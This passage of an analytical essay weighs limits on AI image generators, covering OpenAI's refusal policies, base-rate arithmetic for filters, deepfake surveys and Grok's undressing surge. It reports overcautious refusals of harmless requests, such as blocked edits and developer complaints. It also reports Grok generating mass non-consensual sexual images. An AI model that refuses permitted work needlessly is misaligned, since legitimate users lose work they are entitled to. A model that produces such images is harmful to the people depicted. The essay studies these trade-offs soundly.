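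The difference in permission matters even more. Few people have a lawful reason to copy a banknote in detail. The Princeton post lists American rules under which a picture of a bill must be one-sided and differ substantially from the real bill in size, and the user must destroy all copies after the last use. Software that refuses every detailed copy will therefore rarely block someone who has permission. Most users who upload a photo of a person, by contrast, have every right to edit it. A filter that refused all these edits would mostly block people with permission, such as the woman who wants to see herself in a red swimsuit, but one that allowed them all would let through the man with his colleague's photo.

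A filter can avoid this problem when the request itself is good evidence of abuse. Hardly anyone who asks a program to undress a classmate has the classmate's consent, and no child can consent to a sexual picture. The comparison with banknotes works fairly well in such cases, but badly for swimsuit pictures.

In another respect, the case for stopping fakes when they are made is stronger for images than for banknotes. A fake banknote does its maker no good until somebody accepts it, so cashiers get a chance to catch it. Using a simple model with invented numbers, the National Research Council's committee compared a security feature that deterred 10% of attempts to make counterfeits and 90% of attempts to spend them with one that did the reverse. The first was three times as effective at reducing the amount of counterfeit money in circulation. A fake nude has no such later check, because exposing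 it as fake doesn't undo the humiliation.

### Companies as censors

When Adobe's customers learned about banknote detection, many complained of censorship and worried that the company would block copyrighted or adult pictures next. A product manager told the Associated Press that the feature was "not a step down the road towards Adobe becoming Big Brother". That has proved correct for ordinary photo editing, and people can still retouch nudes in Photoshop. But Adobe's rules for the AI features it added later forbid pornography.

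A serious objection is that a company that decides which pictures its generator will make has a power that most people would give a government only under laws and with courts to check it. In Sheldon's words, "Even with authorisation, Adobe still tells us we're unauthorised." Bradner (2004), in *Cisco next time?*, pointed out that Adobe acted at the central banks' request although no law required it to. If the banks had needed a law, they would have had to defend the restriction in public first.

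Casper and colleagues share some of this worry. They say nobody should trust a few executives to control very powerful AI, and they call for more democratic control. Yet their proposals for image models would leave such executives with much of the say over who may use a model and for what.

Supporters of limits can argue that a company makes a choice whether or not it builds them in. If it carries out every request, it has decided that a man's wish for a nude of his colleague matters more than her objection, and she has no way to appeal. Refusing him doesn't silence him, because he can still say what he likes about her within the law. The service would be making the picture, and people wouldn't call a portrait painter a censor for turning down the same commission. Where the law already forbids the picture, the company is following an existing rule.

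This reply is convincing for sexual images of real people, but it does little to justify refusing political pictures. A cartoon of a minister usually wrongs nobody, so a company that refuses to make one can't claim to be protecting a victim. The comparison with a painter also weakens as a company grows. If one painter refuses a job, the customer can find another, but if a few companies ran all the best generators under similar rules, their refusals would work much like a law nobody had voted for. Companies also have a reason to refuse too much, because one scandal can harm them more than many disappointed users.

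Leaving the rules to legislators would meet part of the objection, but legislators can also go too far. The European Central Bank wanted EU rules to force manufacturers and importers of computer equipment and software to include banknote detection, according to The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*. The Princeton post criticised an earlier version of the idea because it covered any product that can move images into or out of a computer, which would include the internet.

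A company can remove another part of the objection by publishing its rules and giving people like Sheldon someone to appeal to. The central banks wanted secrecy because they feared counterfeiters would try to defeat the system. That was a reason to hide how the detection worked, but Adobe could still have told its customers it existed.

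## The case for a few firm limits and free use otherwise

On a middle view, an image generator should refuse to make a few kinds of gravely harmful images, no matter who asks, and leave everything else to the user. The banned kinds would include sexual images of children and non-consensual intimate images, but not satire, nudity in art, pictures of public figures or offensive jokes. Such a generator would be stricter than the first Stable Diffusion, whose filter anyone could delete, and more permissive than one that refuses pictures of the war in Ukraine.

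The list is short partly because few requests are as clearly abusive as one to undress a classmate. Even a short list blocks some harmless requests, so a woman who wants a nude of herself based on a holiday photo gets the same refusal as a stalker. Supporters of the middle view accept this to prevent fake nudes, but they wouldn't accept similar refusals to prevent rude cartoons of a prime minister.

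### OpenAI's change of policy in 2025

OpenAI moved towards this view on March 25, 2025, when it gave ChatGPT a new image generator based on its GPT-4o model. It had tried to stop its earlier DALL-E generators from depicting any public figure, but the new one could depict adult public figures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says this would help satire, political speech and education.

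Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company was replacing "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" with limits aimed at preventing real-world harm. She argued that employees of AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create, which is similar to Mostaque's complaint about self-appointed people in Palo Alto.

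Jang also argued that companies overlook the benefits they prevent. If OpenAI refused to make memes because some people use them to hurt others, nobody could point to the jokes that were lost. Jang thought it wrong to make people justify small everyday pleasures against hypothetical worst cases. This is a good argument for allowing memes, but victims can be as hard to see as lost jokes. Sexual deepfakes were already a real problem by 2025, and OpenAI continued to bar them.

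Some of the old refusals were hard to defend. Jang notes that earlier models refused requests like "make this person heavier" and "make this person's eyes look more Asian", which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or Asian. OpenAI now allowed hateful symbols in educational or neutral pictures that didn't praise extremists, and it generally allowed violence in fiction and art. It still barred erotic images, extremist propaganda, the promotion of self-harm and visual instructions for making weapons, and it began refusing to imitate the style of living artists.

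The rules were strictest for children. At launch, OpenAI refused all edits to realistic photos of children, so a parent couldn't add a party hat to a birthday picture. Users could still generate a realistic picture of a child who didn't exist. OpenAI set its age-estimation program to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults couldn't edit photos of themselves. It also refused to generate realistic pictures of public figures under 18.

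Adult public figures could opt out of appearing in generated pictures. The University of Technology Sydney, or UTS (2025), warned that a more powerful and less censored tool would increase fears about deepfakes, and observed that politicians had apparently either decided against opting out or didn't know they could. Their failure to opt out is therefore weak evidence that they agreed to appear. A minister can also use an opt-out to escape satire.

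Other critics thought OpenAI was still too strict. *Fun With GPT-4o Image Generation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took a stand "against the Fun Police" and argued that two years of widely available deepfake tools had done minimal harm. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ten-country survey on generated intimate images. The survey supports keeping the ban on sexual deepfakes more than it supports restoring the ban on images of public figures.

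### Judging likely harm

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) described a further change, from "a raw taxonomy-matching approach" to evaluating the risk of output that would do real harm. In September, OpenAI added in its account of Images 2.5 that it had studied how harms arise in actual use.

A filter that matches categories looks for listed content, such as bare skin or blood, while one that judges outcomes estimates the harm a picture would do. A medical student's drawing of breast surgery contains skin and blood but is harmless. A realistic picture of a candidate taking an envelope of cash contains neither but could mislead voters. Judging outcomes could therefore allow some pictures that a category filter would block, and block some that it would allow. OpenAI presented the shift as a change in how it evaluates its safeguards and didn't list any requests that it now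 treats differently, so it's unclear how much changed for users.

Judging each picture by its likely outcome is also awkward to combine with firm limits. A user can predict how a company will apply a rule against undressing people in photos, but not how a program will estimate the harm of a particular picture. The program must infer the user's purpose too, which is largely unnecessary with a short list of firm limits. Fixed rules probably make sense for the most serious harms, and judgement for borderline pictures of other kinds.

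### Dividing users as well as pictures

A company can also give some users more freedom than others. It then needs evidence about the user, the customer or the person in the picture, and people can fake or misuse all of it.

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can choose between two levels of filtering, according to OpenAI's *Image generation*. The default, "auto", limits some content that may be unsuitable for children, and "low" is less restrictive. Choosing "low" shows only that a developer wants fewer refusals. A developer making an app for adult artists could have a good reason to choose it, but someone hoping to sell fake nudes would also want fewer refusals. Nor can the setting be used to judge the person typing the prompt, who is usually the developer's customer. OpenAI recommends that developers send a coded identifier for each customer, which could help link repeated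 abuse to one person, but doesn't require it.

The looser setting, "low", may not give honest developers much freedom. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer describes asking for a television aerobics class led by two women in goth make-up and black leotards. An earlier image model refused the request on "low", but ChatGPT made the picture from the same words. Another developer complains of refusals for prompts such as a woman getting ready for a party. People who get what they want rarely post about it, so the thread doesn't show how common the problem was.

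An adult mode relies on evidence of age. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for verified adults from December, as quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026*. OpenAI postponed the launch several times, and it still had no date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The plan covered only text, techyes reported, so it wouldn't have allowed erotic pictures.

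OpenAI did introduce the age checks. According to LexisNexis, ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and adults it misjudges can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company. A teenager could get past such checks by writing like an adult or using an older brother's selfie. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that since August 2026 OpenAI has put users it identifies as minors into a stricter version. Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for families, tested that version and found its safeguards didn't work as promised, according to Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

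Even a perfect age check would do little to protect the woman whose colleague uploads her photo, because he is an adult. Age is relevant to what a user may see, so an adult mode is a reasonable way to allow nudes of invented people, but a user's age can't show that a real person has agreed to appear in one. Musk's standard for Grok's image generator, which techyes quotes as anything "allowed in an R-rated movie", also doesn't require consent, which actors in such films have given. Adobe and Stability AI avoid the problem by forbidding pornography, but this also rules out pictures that wrong nobody.

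Verified professional access relies on an organisation's identity and promises. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, allow the company to exempt particular partners from some rules after reviewing who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have. OpenAI's example is national security and law enforcement work. A similar arrangement would have helped Jason Sheldon, who had the Bank of England's permission to reproduce banknotes but no way to prove it in Photoshop. But an employee with a grudge could use an honest employer's access to make a fake nude. Such arrangements also suit large institutions better than a freelance artist with no compliance department.

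Only a requirement to get consent from the person depicted directly addresses the wrong done to them. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* told users not to edit pictures of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, that forbids drawing a moustache on a picture of a friend without asking. The company's usage policies ban using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which does not rule out an obvious cartoon. Under either rule, the company usually has only the user's word that the person consented, and a man who would make a fake nude of his colleague would also lie about having her permission.

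OpenAI asked for better evidence of consent with Sora 2, a video generator it released in September 2025. It restricted uploads showing a realistic person, according to its *Sora 2 system card*. People who wanted to appear in videos could record themselves in the app and choose who could use their likeness. A recording is harder to fake than a ticked box, though someone might still fool the check with a deepfake or bully a partner into recording themselves. People may also agree to one joke and then appear in a crueller one, so they need to be able to withdraw permission. This method suits private people best. It would ruin political satire, because few politicians would agree to be mocked.

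### Humiliation and deception

Supporters of stricter limits object that limits covering only grave harm would miss most bullying and fraud. The request "make this person heavier" is harmless when the user is planning a costume, but a schoolgirl's classmates could use the same request to torment her. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that users might harass someone in ways that only the target would recognise.

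OpenAI's guidance for developers illustrates the difficulty. Its example of a blocked request is a poster "humiliating my coworker with insulting captions". This is easy to refuse because the user has stated the purpose. The sample code then suggests that the user remove the abusive language and "focus on neutral visual details". This advice is useful to someone whose harmless request was blocked by mistake, but a bully could also follow it, perhaps by asking for a plain picture of the coworker and adding the captions later.

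Deception is often just as hard to detect. A picture of a dented car might be for a driving course or for a false insurance claim. OpenAI's rules forbid fraud and harassment as well as fake nudes, but a filter can't enforce them against users who don't reveal their purpose.

Supporters of the middle view can reply that a filter strict enough to stop these uses would have to refuse many ordinary edits. That is a good reason to keep the filter narrow, but it means the list leaves out some grave harms, such as a fraud that empties a pensioner's savings. The list covers only the grave harms that a company can recognise from the request or the picture. People harmed in other ways must rely on reports, account bans and the law.

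### Why a short list may grow

Defenders of open tools worry, by contrast, that a company allowed to refuse some pictures will find reasons to refuse more. OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 provide some evidence for this. They covered eight named kinds of forbidden content, including political content, and a ninth group for everything else. In that last group, OpenAI listed religious satire alongside compromising fakes of real people among the things "that should be protected against". OpenAI designed the test prompts to break its rules, so the tests don't show that ChatGPT refuses ordinary jokes about a pope. Still, OpenAI would have no reason to list religious satire there if it left satire to its users.

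Lists of forbidden pictures tend to grow because companies hear more easily from people who want an addition than from people who would lose by it. An offended church or a worried illustrator can complain now, but someone who will want a forbidden picture next year doesn't know it yet.

But limits don't inevitably grow, since OpenAI dropped its ban on public figures in 2025. Windows Central's *I love ChatGPT-4o's unhinged image-generation capabilities* expressed the fear that OpenAI would soon take the new freedom back. The company has kept some of that freedom. Its current rule on likenesses makes no exception for public figures, so a fake that could pass for a photo of a minister now requires the minister's consent, while an obvious caricature doesn't. This rule allows less than an opt-out would, but it leaves room for most satire.

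A company could slow the growth of its list of limits by banning a type of picture only if it meets three conditions: it would seriously wrong an identifiable person or sexualise a child, few people would want it for a harmless purpose, and a filter could recognise it. Sexual images of children and pictures that undress a classmate meet all three. Religious satire fails the first, and edits that make someone look heavier fail the second. Imitations of living artists probably fail the second too, because many people who ask for a familiar style just want a nice picture.

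A company that sets itself such a test can also drop it. OpenAI lets users appeal when they think it has enforced a rule wrongly, but they can't use that appeal to challenge the rule itself. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now make 4 billion images a week with its tools, so even a rule that blocks one request in a million would block about 4,000 a week.

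## What follows when only a small share of users is abusive

Defenders of open tools object that limits burden many harmless users because of a few abusive ones. Supporters of limits answer that even a small share of a very popular tool's users can hurt many people. Both arguments start from a low base rate, the share of users or requests that is abusive before any filtering. The arithmetic in both is sound, but neither shows how much harm a filter prevents for each harmless request it refuses.

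### A small share of billions

The total harm a tool does is the product of three numbers:

total harm = number of images × abusive share × average harm per abusive image

People were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The company doesn't say what share of them is abusive. An assumed share of 1 in 100,000 would mean 30,000 abusive images a week, or about 1.5 million a year. The weekly figure would be 3,000 at 1 in a million and 300,000 at 1 in 10,000.

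For a service that makes 3 billion images a week, "99.999% of images are harmless" and "30,000 abusive images a week" describe the same situation, although the first sounds reassuring and the second alarming. The number of abusive images also grows as the tool becomes more popular, even if their share stays the same. At 1 in 100,000, another billion images a week would include 10,000 more abusive ones.

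The average harm per image hides large differences. A cruel caricature that two friends laugh at and a fake nude that spreads through a school both count as one abusive image. It makes more sense to estimate the harm separately for each kind of abuse, because a very rare kind can still do most of the damage.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hosted service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its filter blocks 95% of the abusive requests (the catch rate) and 1% of the harmless ones (the false alarm rate). These numbers are invented, and real error rates depend on the kind of picture and the wording of the request.

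The filter blocks 950 abusive requests and misses 50. It also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Of its 10,940 blocks, only 950 are right, or 8.7%. In general, if r is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the chance p that a blocked request is abusive is

p = r × c / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

The result is so low because harmless requests outnumber abusive ones by 999 to 1. Wrongly blocking a small share of the harmless requests therefore produces more blocks than correctly blocking nearly all of the abusive ones.

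Defenders of open tools can fairly point out that more than nine in ten of these blocks hit somebody harmless. The filter still lets through 99% of harmless requests, so a woman uploading her own holiday photo has a 1% chance of being refused. A company deciding what to do about someone it has just refused should consider that there is an 8.7% chance the person is abusive.

Raising the catch rate to 100% would raise the share of correct blocks only to 9.1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%. The 50 missed requests still matter a great deal to the people in those pictures, so a company can't simply accept a lower catch rate to spare harmless users.

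If 1 in 100,000 requests were abusive, about one in a thousand of the same filter's blocks would be correct. If people sent 3 billion requests a week, the filter would stop 28,500 abusive images and wrongly refuse about 30 million requests.

### When a refusal is worth its cost

Thirty million wrongful refusals sound intolerable, and so do 28,500 abusive images. To compare them, let h be the harm that a refusal prevents when the request is abusive, and b the cost of a wrongful refusal when it is harmless. A refusal prevents h with probability p and costs b with probability 1 − p, so blocking does more good than harm on average when

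p × h > (1 − p) × b

In the example with 1,000 abusive requests in a million, the filter wrongly refuses 9,990 requests and stops 950 abusive ones, or about 10.5 wrongful refusals for each abusive request stopped. Blocking is therefore worthwhile if h is more than 10.5 times b. If half of the abusive users then got the same picture from another tool, each block would prevent only half as much harm on average, and h would have to be more than 21 times b. The threshold thus depends on how many abusive users switch tools, which is a separate question.

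| Base rate | Share of blocks that are right | Blocking pays if h exceeds | The same, if half of the abuse moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 1.04 × b | 2.1 × b |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 10.5 × b | 21 × b |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 105 × b | 210 × b |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,050 × b | 2,100 × b |

A wrongful refusal usually causes the woman with the holiday photo a minute of irritation, or at worst deprives her of a picture she would have liked. Almost everyone would say that having colleagues pass round a fake nude of you is more than 21 times as bad. Even 2,100 times seems plausible, though a defender of open tools could reasonably disagree. For a rude cartoon of a prime minister, h is close to zero, so blocking it isn't worthwhile even if the filter recognises such cartoons perfectly. The rule therefore supports limits on a few grave kinds of abuse far more strongly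 than limits in general.

It's easy to overestimate h, which is only the harm a refusal prevents, not all the harm the picture would do. If the man with his colleague's photo rewords his request and succeeds, the first refusal has prevented nothing. It's also easy to underestimate b. A refused political cartoon is a loss to its readers as well as to the person who wanted to make it.

The 8.7% is an average over very different requests. "Undress my classmate" is almost certainly abusive, while "make the dress shorter" usually isn't. If a filter estimates p for each request, the company can rearrange the rule and block only when

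p > b / (b + h)

If h is 100 times b, the company should refuse any request that has more than about a 1% chance of being abusive. Most of the requests it refused would be legitimate, but the refusals would still do more good than harm.

By the same reasoning, the company should be much more cautious about harsher measures. Suppose that suspending a harmless user's account does 50 times as much damage as wrongly refusing a request, and that suspending an abusive user prevents the same harm as refusing the request. The company should then suspend an account only when the chance of abuse is above 33%. After a single flag, the chance is 8.7%, which would justify refusing the request but not suspending the account, and certainly not calling the police.

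A human check can establish whether a report is correct. The *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* states that the charity assessed 451,210 reports that year and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained or led to child sexual abuse material. That is 69%, far better than the imaginary filter, but treating every report as proof would still have been a mistake in about 140,000 cases.

### What a second flag adds

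A company can also wait for more evidence from the same account. The filter in the example flags 95% of abusive requests and 1% of harmless ones, so each independent flag multiplies the odds of abuse by 95. If 1 account in 1,000 is abusive, the odds start at 1 to 999. One flag raises them to 95 to 999, which is the same 8.7% as before, and a second raises them to 9,025 to 999, or about 90%. On the assumptions above, that is enough for a suspension.

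This calculation assumes that the account has made two requests and the filter has flagged both. Two flags among 200 requests are much weaker evidence of abuse. With a false alarm rate of 1%, a harmless user who makes 200 requests has about a 60% chance of collecting at least two flags. A company that suspends people after a fixed number of flags, regardless of how much they use the tool, will therefore mostly punish its heaviest users.

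Independence between flags is the harder condition to meet. A medical illustrator who draws breast surgery will request images showing bare skin and blood on Monday and again on Tuesday. If the filter wrongly flags Monday's request, it will probably flag Tuesday's for the same reason, so the second flag provides very little evidence about the illustrator's intentions.

In an extreme case, 1% of harmless users do work of this kind, and the filter flags all their requests and none from other harmless users. The overall false alarm rate is still 1%. Among a million accounts, the filter would now flag two requests out of two for about 900 abusive users and 9,990 harmless ones. The chance of abuse after two flags would be 8.3%, slightly lower than after one, because the filter misses a few abusive requests each time. For real users, the chance falls between this figure and the 90%. If a harmless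 user with one flag had a 50% chance of getting another on the next request, two flags would mean a 15% chance of abuse.

Evidence of a different kind, such as a complaint from a woman in one of the pictures, is more useful than another flag from the same filter. Complaints can be malicious, but they don't go wrong for the same reasons as a filter that reacts to bare skin.

### How many people admit to making sexual deepfakes

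The rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 are assumptions. The closest thing to a measured base rate comes from surveys that ask people what they have done.

The best-known estimate comes from the ten-country survey that also produced the 2.2% figure for victims. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 16,693 adults whom YouGov surveyed in May and June 2023. Of these, 1.8% (margin of error 1.4% to 2.2%) admitted to having made sexual deepfakes of someone, shared them or threatened to share them since turning 18. Taken separately, 1.0% admitted to making them, 1.0% to threatening to share them and 0.7% to sharing them. The combined figure ranged from 0.3% in Belgium to 2.6% in the United States. The figure for victims also combines several kinds of abuse, and only 1.2% said that someone had created a sexual deepfake of them.

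These numbers cover only videos. Umbach and colleagues asked people with experience of digitally altered sexual images whether the material included a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake, so someone who had made only a fake nude photo would not have counted. The survey also predates most of today's easy photo editing, so it probably understates how many people have since misused image generators.

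A newer survey by Umbach and other colleagues included photos. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, reports that 3.2% of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States admitted making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. When asked how often they had "posted, sent, or shown" a fake or altered sexual image of another adult without permission, 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States reported having done so. The American share is the same as in 2023, so the higher total isn't clear evidence of growth, especially as a different company recruited the participants.

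The British figure of 6.1% for making, sharing or threatening to share a sexual deepfake without consent is hard to reconcile with other British surveys. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), based on more than 2,000 adults, found that 8% had made a deepfake of any kind. A survey of 1,700 people by the consultancy Crest Advisory, which Paul reported for the broadcaster LBC, put that share at almost one in 20. Crest's question, according to Turner, covered humorous and political deepfakes as well as sexual ones, so it is odd that its figure is lower than 6.1%. Some of the 6.1% may only have shared deepfakes that others made, but at least part of the gap probably comes from who answered and how the questions were worded.

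Surveys of young people vary even more. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual abuse, asked 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024, "Have you ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else?" Twenty-four people, or 2%, said yes. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) gives a figure of 8% for 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17, but its category, "AI-generated nudes or sexual content", is much wider. It covers content showing the teenagers themselves or people who don't exist, and its definition includes revealing clothes.

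Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, found that 55.3% of 557 American teenagers had made at least one image with a nudify tool. That figure includes consensual images, but 36.3% of the same teenagers said someone had made such an image of them without their consent, compared with 6% in Thorn's survey who said they had been targets. Teenagers' behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in so short a time, so until other researchers get similar results, it seems safer to treat Steel's figures as outliers.

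People have obvious reasons to hide this behaviour, and Thorn recruited everyone under 18 through their parents or carers, which probably discouraged admissions. But false admissions matter more when the behaviour is rare, for the same reason that most of a filter's alarms are false. If 1% of innocent people ticked "yes" by mistake or as a joke, a survey in a country with no offenders would still find about 1%. YouGov's checks for bots and for people who rush through the questions reduce this problem but don't remove it. Estimates of one or two percent are therefore good evidence that offenders are a small minority, but not good evidence of their exact share.

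All these surveys count people who have ever done something, while a filter screens individual requests. Suppose that 1% of users each make five abusive images, and that the average user makes 500 images in total. Then only 1 image in 10,000 is abusive. Mostaque's 2022 guess that 99% of users had good intentions is close to the survey estimates, and it is compatible with thousands of harmless images for every abusive one. The abusive share on a given service could be much lower or higher, because people who want fake nudes can use a nudify site instead of ChatGPT, and abuse was probably far more common on Grok than on stricter services.

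### Counting images of child abuse

Surveys are of little use for measuring AI-generated child sexual abuse material, since few people would admit to making it. The IWF instead counts the images its analysts find. According to Pandey, they found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was therefore about 2.8 times as high as in 2025. Headlines gave the rise as 40% because they compared six months with twelve.

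Other IWF figures differ because they count other things. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026) notes that the half-year total covers only still images. The charity also counted 8,029 images and videos together in 2025, a rise of 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of reports containing such material rose by 154% that year, from 193 to 491, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The problem in 2025 can therefore look nearly stable or explosive, depending on which of these two rises is quoted.

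A rising count also doesn't show how severe the material is. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) reports that 65% of the 3,443 AI videos from 2025 were in the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of other videos. The average harm per image in the formula for total harm may therefore be rising along with the number of images.

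Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed somebody had faked the images. That is already more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may come from ordinary editing software rather than AI.

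None of these counts gives a base rate. Analysts find only part of the abusive material, and much of it probably comes from private computers, where nobody counts the harmless images either. The tiny fraction you would get by dividing 6,310 images by the billions that people make each week would therefore be meaningless. The counts do show that the number of abusive images isn't negligible, however small their share.

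### Few offenders and few victims

The assumed 30,000 abusive images a week could come from 30,000 people who make one each, or from 300 people who make 100 each, and the best response depends on which. Closing accounts would work well against 300 persistent offenders, as long as they couldn't easily open new ones. Even a poor filter that caught 20% of abusive requests would have an 89% chance of flagging someone at least once in ten attempts, if its misses were independent. The misses may not be independent, because someone who finds wording that gets past the filter can use it again. Against 30,000 people who each do it once, only a limit that acts on the first request can help.

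The evidence suggests that there are both occasional and habitual offenders. In the survey Hedrih describes, people who had made sexual deepfakes most often said they did it to experiment with the technology or to show off, which sounds more like a lapse than a habit. But 12% mentioned financial gain, and people who sell pictures presumably make a lot of them.

Images also tend to turn up in batches. The Japan Times reported that IWF analysts found 1,286 AI-generated videos on 210 webpages in the first half of 2025. These figures don't show how many offenders there were, because one page can hold several people's work and one person can post on many pages. In Thorn's survey, 82 young people said they had been targets and only 24 said they had made such images. Some creators surely lied or were outside the age group, but one boy can also target a whole class. In 2023, male students at Westfield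 High School in New Jersey used a nudify app on photos of more than 30 girls, according to Common Sense Media.

Some people are also more likely to be victims than others. Pandey reports that girls appeared in 98% of the IWF's AI images from early 2026 for which analysts had recorded age and gender. Most of the children were between seven and 13, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Shultz's audit found a similar gender imbalance among members of parliament. An average risk per person would therefore understate the danger to girls and women in public life and overstate it for most other people.

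In the ten countries, however, a larger share of men (1.6%) than women (0.7%) told Umbach and colleagues that someone had created a sexual deepfake of them. One possible reason is that many women don't know such pictures of them exist. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) points out that people can't report images made or shared without their knowledge. Blackmail victims, by contrast, always know about the images. Careless answers could also distort percentages this small. The evidence that women and girls are the main targets is strong for pictures that circulate online, but weaker for private threats.

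### Small costs to many and grave harm to one

The blocking rule weighs the total irritation of thousands of harmless users against the harm to one person. Many people think this is the wrong way to decide. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering electric shocks. His rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to an hour of agony.

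On this view, each of the 30 million wrongful refusals a week is a separate small complaint, and none is nearly as serious as that of a woman whose colleague has made a fake nude of her. If small harms never add up to outweigh a grave one, the table of ratios is irrelevant and the filter is justified however small the share of abusive users.

Taken that far, the principle would forbid many things we accept. Some people die because lorries deliver flowers, and no customer would lose much by going without a bouquet, yet hardly anyone thinks we should ban the deliveries. The principle would also rule out all cameras and image generators, because somebody will eventually use one to do something terrible, however good the filters are.

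Some philosophers take a middle course. Alex Voorhoeve argued in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) that smaller claims can add up against a larger one only if they are serious enough compared with it. A minute's irritation would not count against the harm of a fake nude, but the loss of a livelihood might. This fits most people's reaction to Jones's case, but it is hard to say how serious a smaller claim must be to count.

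Another approach is to ask what people would choose before knowing whether they will become victims. Suppose a woman asks for ten images a week and faces the same risk as everyone else of appearing in an abusive one. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and one victim per abusive image, the filter in the example would wrongly refuse her about five times a year. But it would spare her roughly a 1 in 200 chance each year of appearing in an abusive picture, or 1 in 400 if half of the abuse moved elsewhere. Both the refusals and the protection are hers, so the choice doesn't sacrifice one person for another. Many people would accept this trade if the picture was a fake nude, but almost nobody would if it was a mildly insulting cartoon.

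The risk isn't the same for everyone. A middle-aged man whom nobody wants to undress in a fake image would put up with the refusals for other people's safety and gain almost nothing himself. Still, he can't reasonably complain much about losing five minutes a year when a schoolgirl gains so much more protection.

In *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, Hannah Swirsky, the IWF's head of policy, says she wants companies to build "tools which cannot be abused this way". Taken literally, this would mean tolerating any number of wrongful refusals in order to prevent even one abusive image. The demand is easier to defend here than anywhere else, because the harm is extreme and nobody has a legitimate need for the pictures. Strict limits can still affect legitimate users, though. Most parents lost very little when OpenAI refused to edit photos of children, but a charity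 that makes leaflets about children's health might lose a good deal.

People like that charity's designer and the medical illustrator may have the strongest objection to adding up small inconveniences. A filter tends to make the same mistake about the same person, so some users will hardly ever be refused and others will be refused every working day. If false alarms were random, everyone would instead lose a few minutes a year. The illustrator's hundredth refusal could lose her a commission, which is comparable to the serious harms other people suffer. A company that looks only at its average false alarm rate won't notice how often she is refused.

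## Whether a tool's design changes how many people abuse it

Someone who would never look for a nudify site might still type a few words under a stranger's photo to get the same result, if the feature is right there and other people seem to be using it for fun. If many people are like that, the company that designs a tool partly determines how many of its users are abusive. Mostaque's estimate that 99 percent of users have good intentions doesn't account for this possibility, and neither do base-rate calculations that assume a fixed share of abusive users when judging what a filter should do.

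Grok on X is the best available test because its owner changed the tool several times within a few weeks and many of the results were public.

### From "Spicy" mode to the block on undressing

In August 2025 xAI gave Grok a "Spicy" mode, which let people make adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's own website. On X, anyone can mention the @grok account in a reply to a post, and the account answers in public, with a picture if the user asked for one. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* dates the first sexual deepfakes from the account to summer 2025, and *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes requests to undress people as escalating throughout December.

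In late December Musk announced that X users could edit any picture on the platform with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) says use of the feature rose sharply on December 29. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) instead dates the rise to December 31, when Musk posted Grok pictures of himself in a bikini and of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. It reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

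The two dates are compatible. The Center's total for the 11 days from December 29 is 4.6 million images. If that total is comparable with the count for the last nine of those days, Grok posted about 200,000 images on December 29 and 30. That is most of the total for the nine days before Musk's posts. Use probably began to rise once people could edit images with one click, but the much larger increase came after Musk, who owns the platform, showed people how to use the feature.

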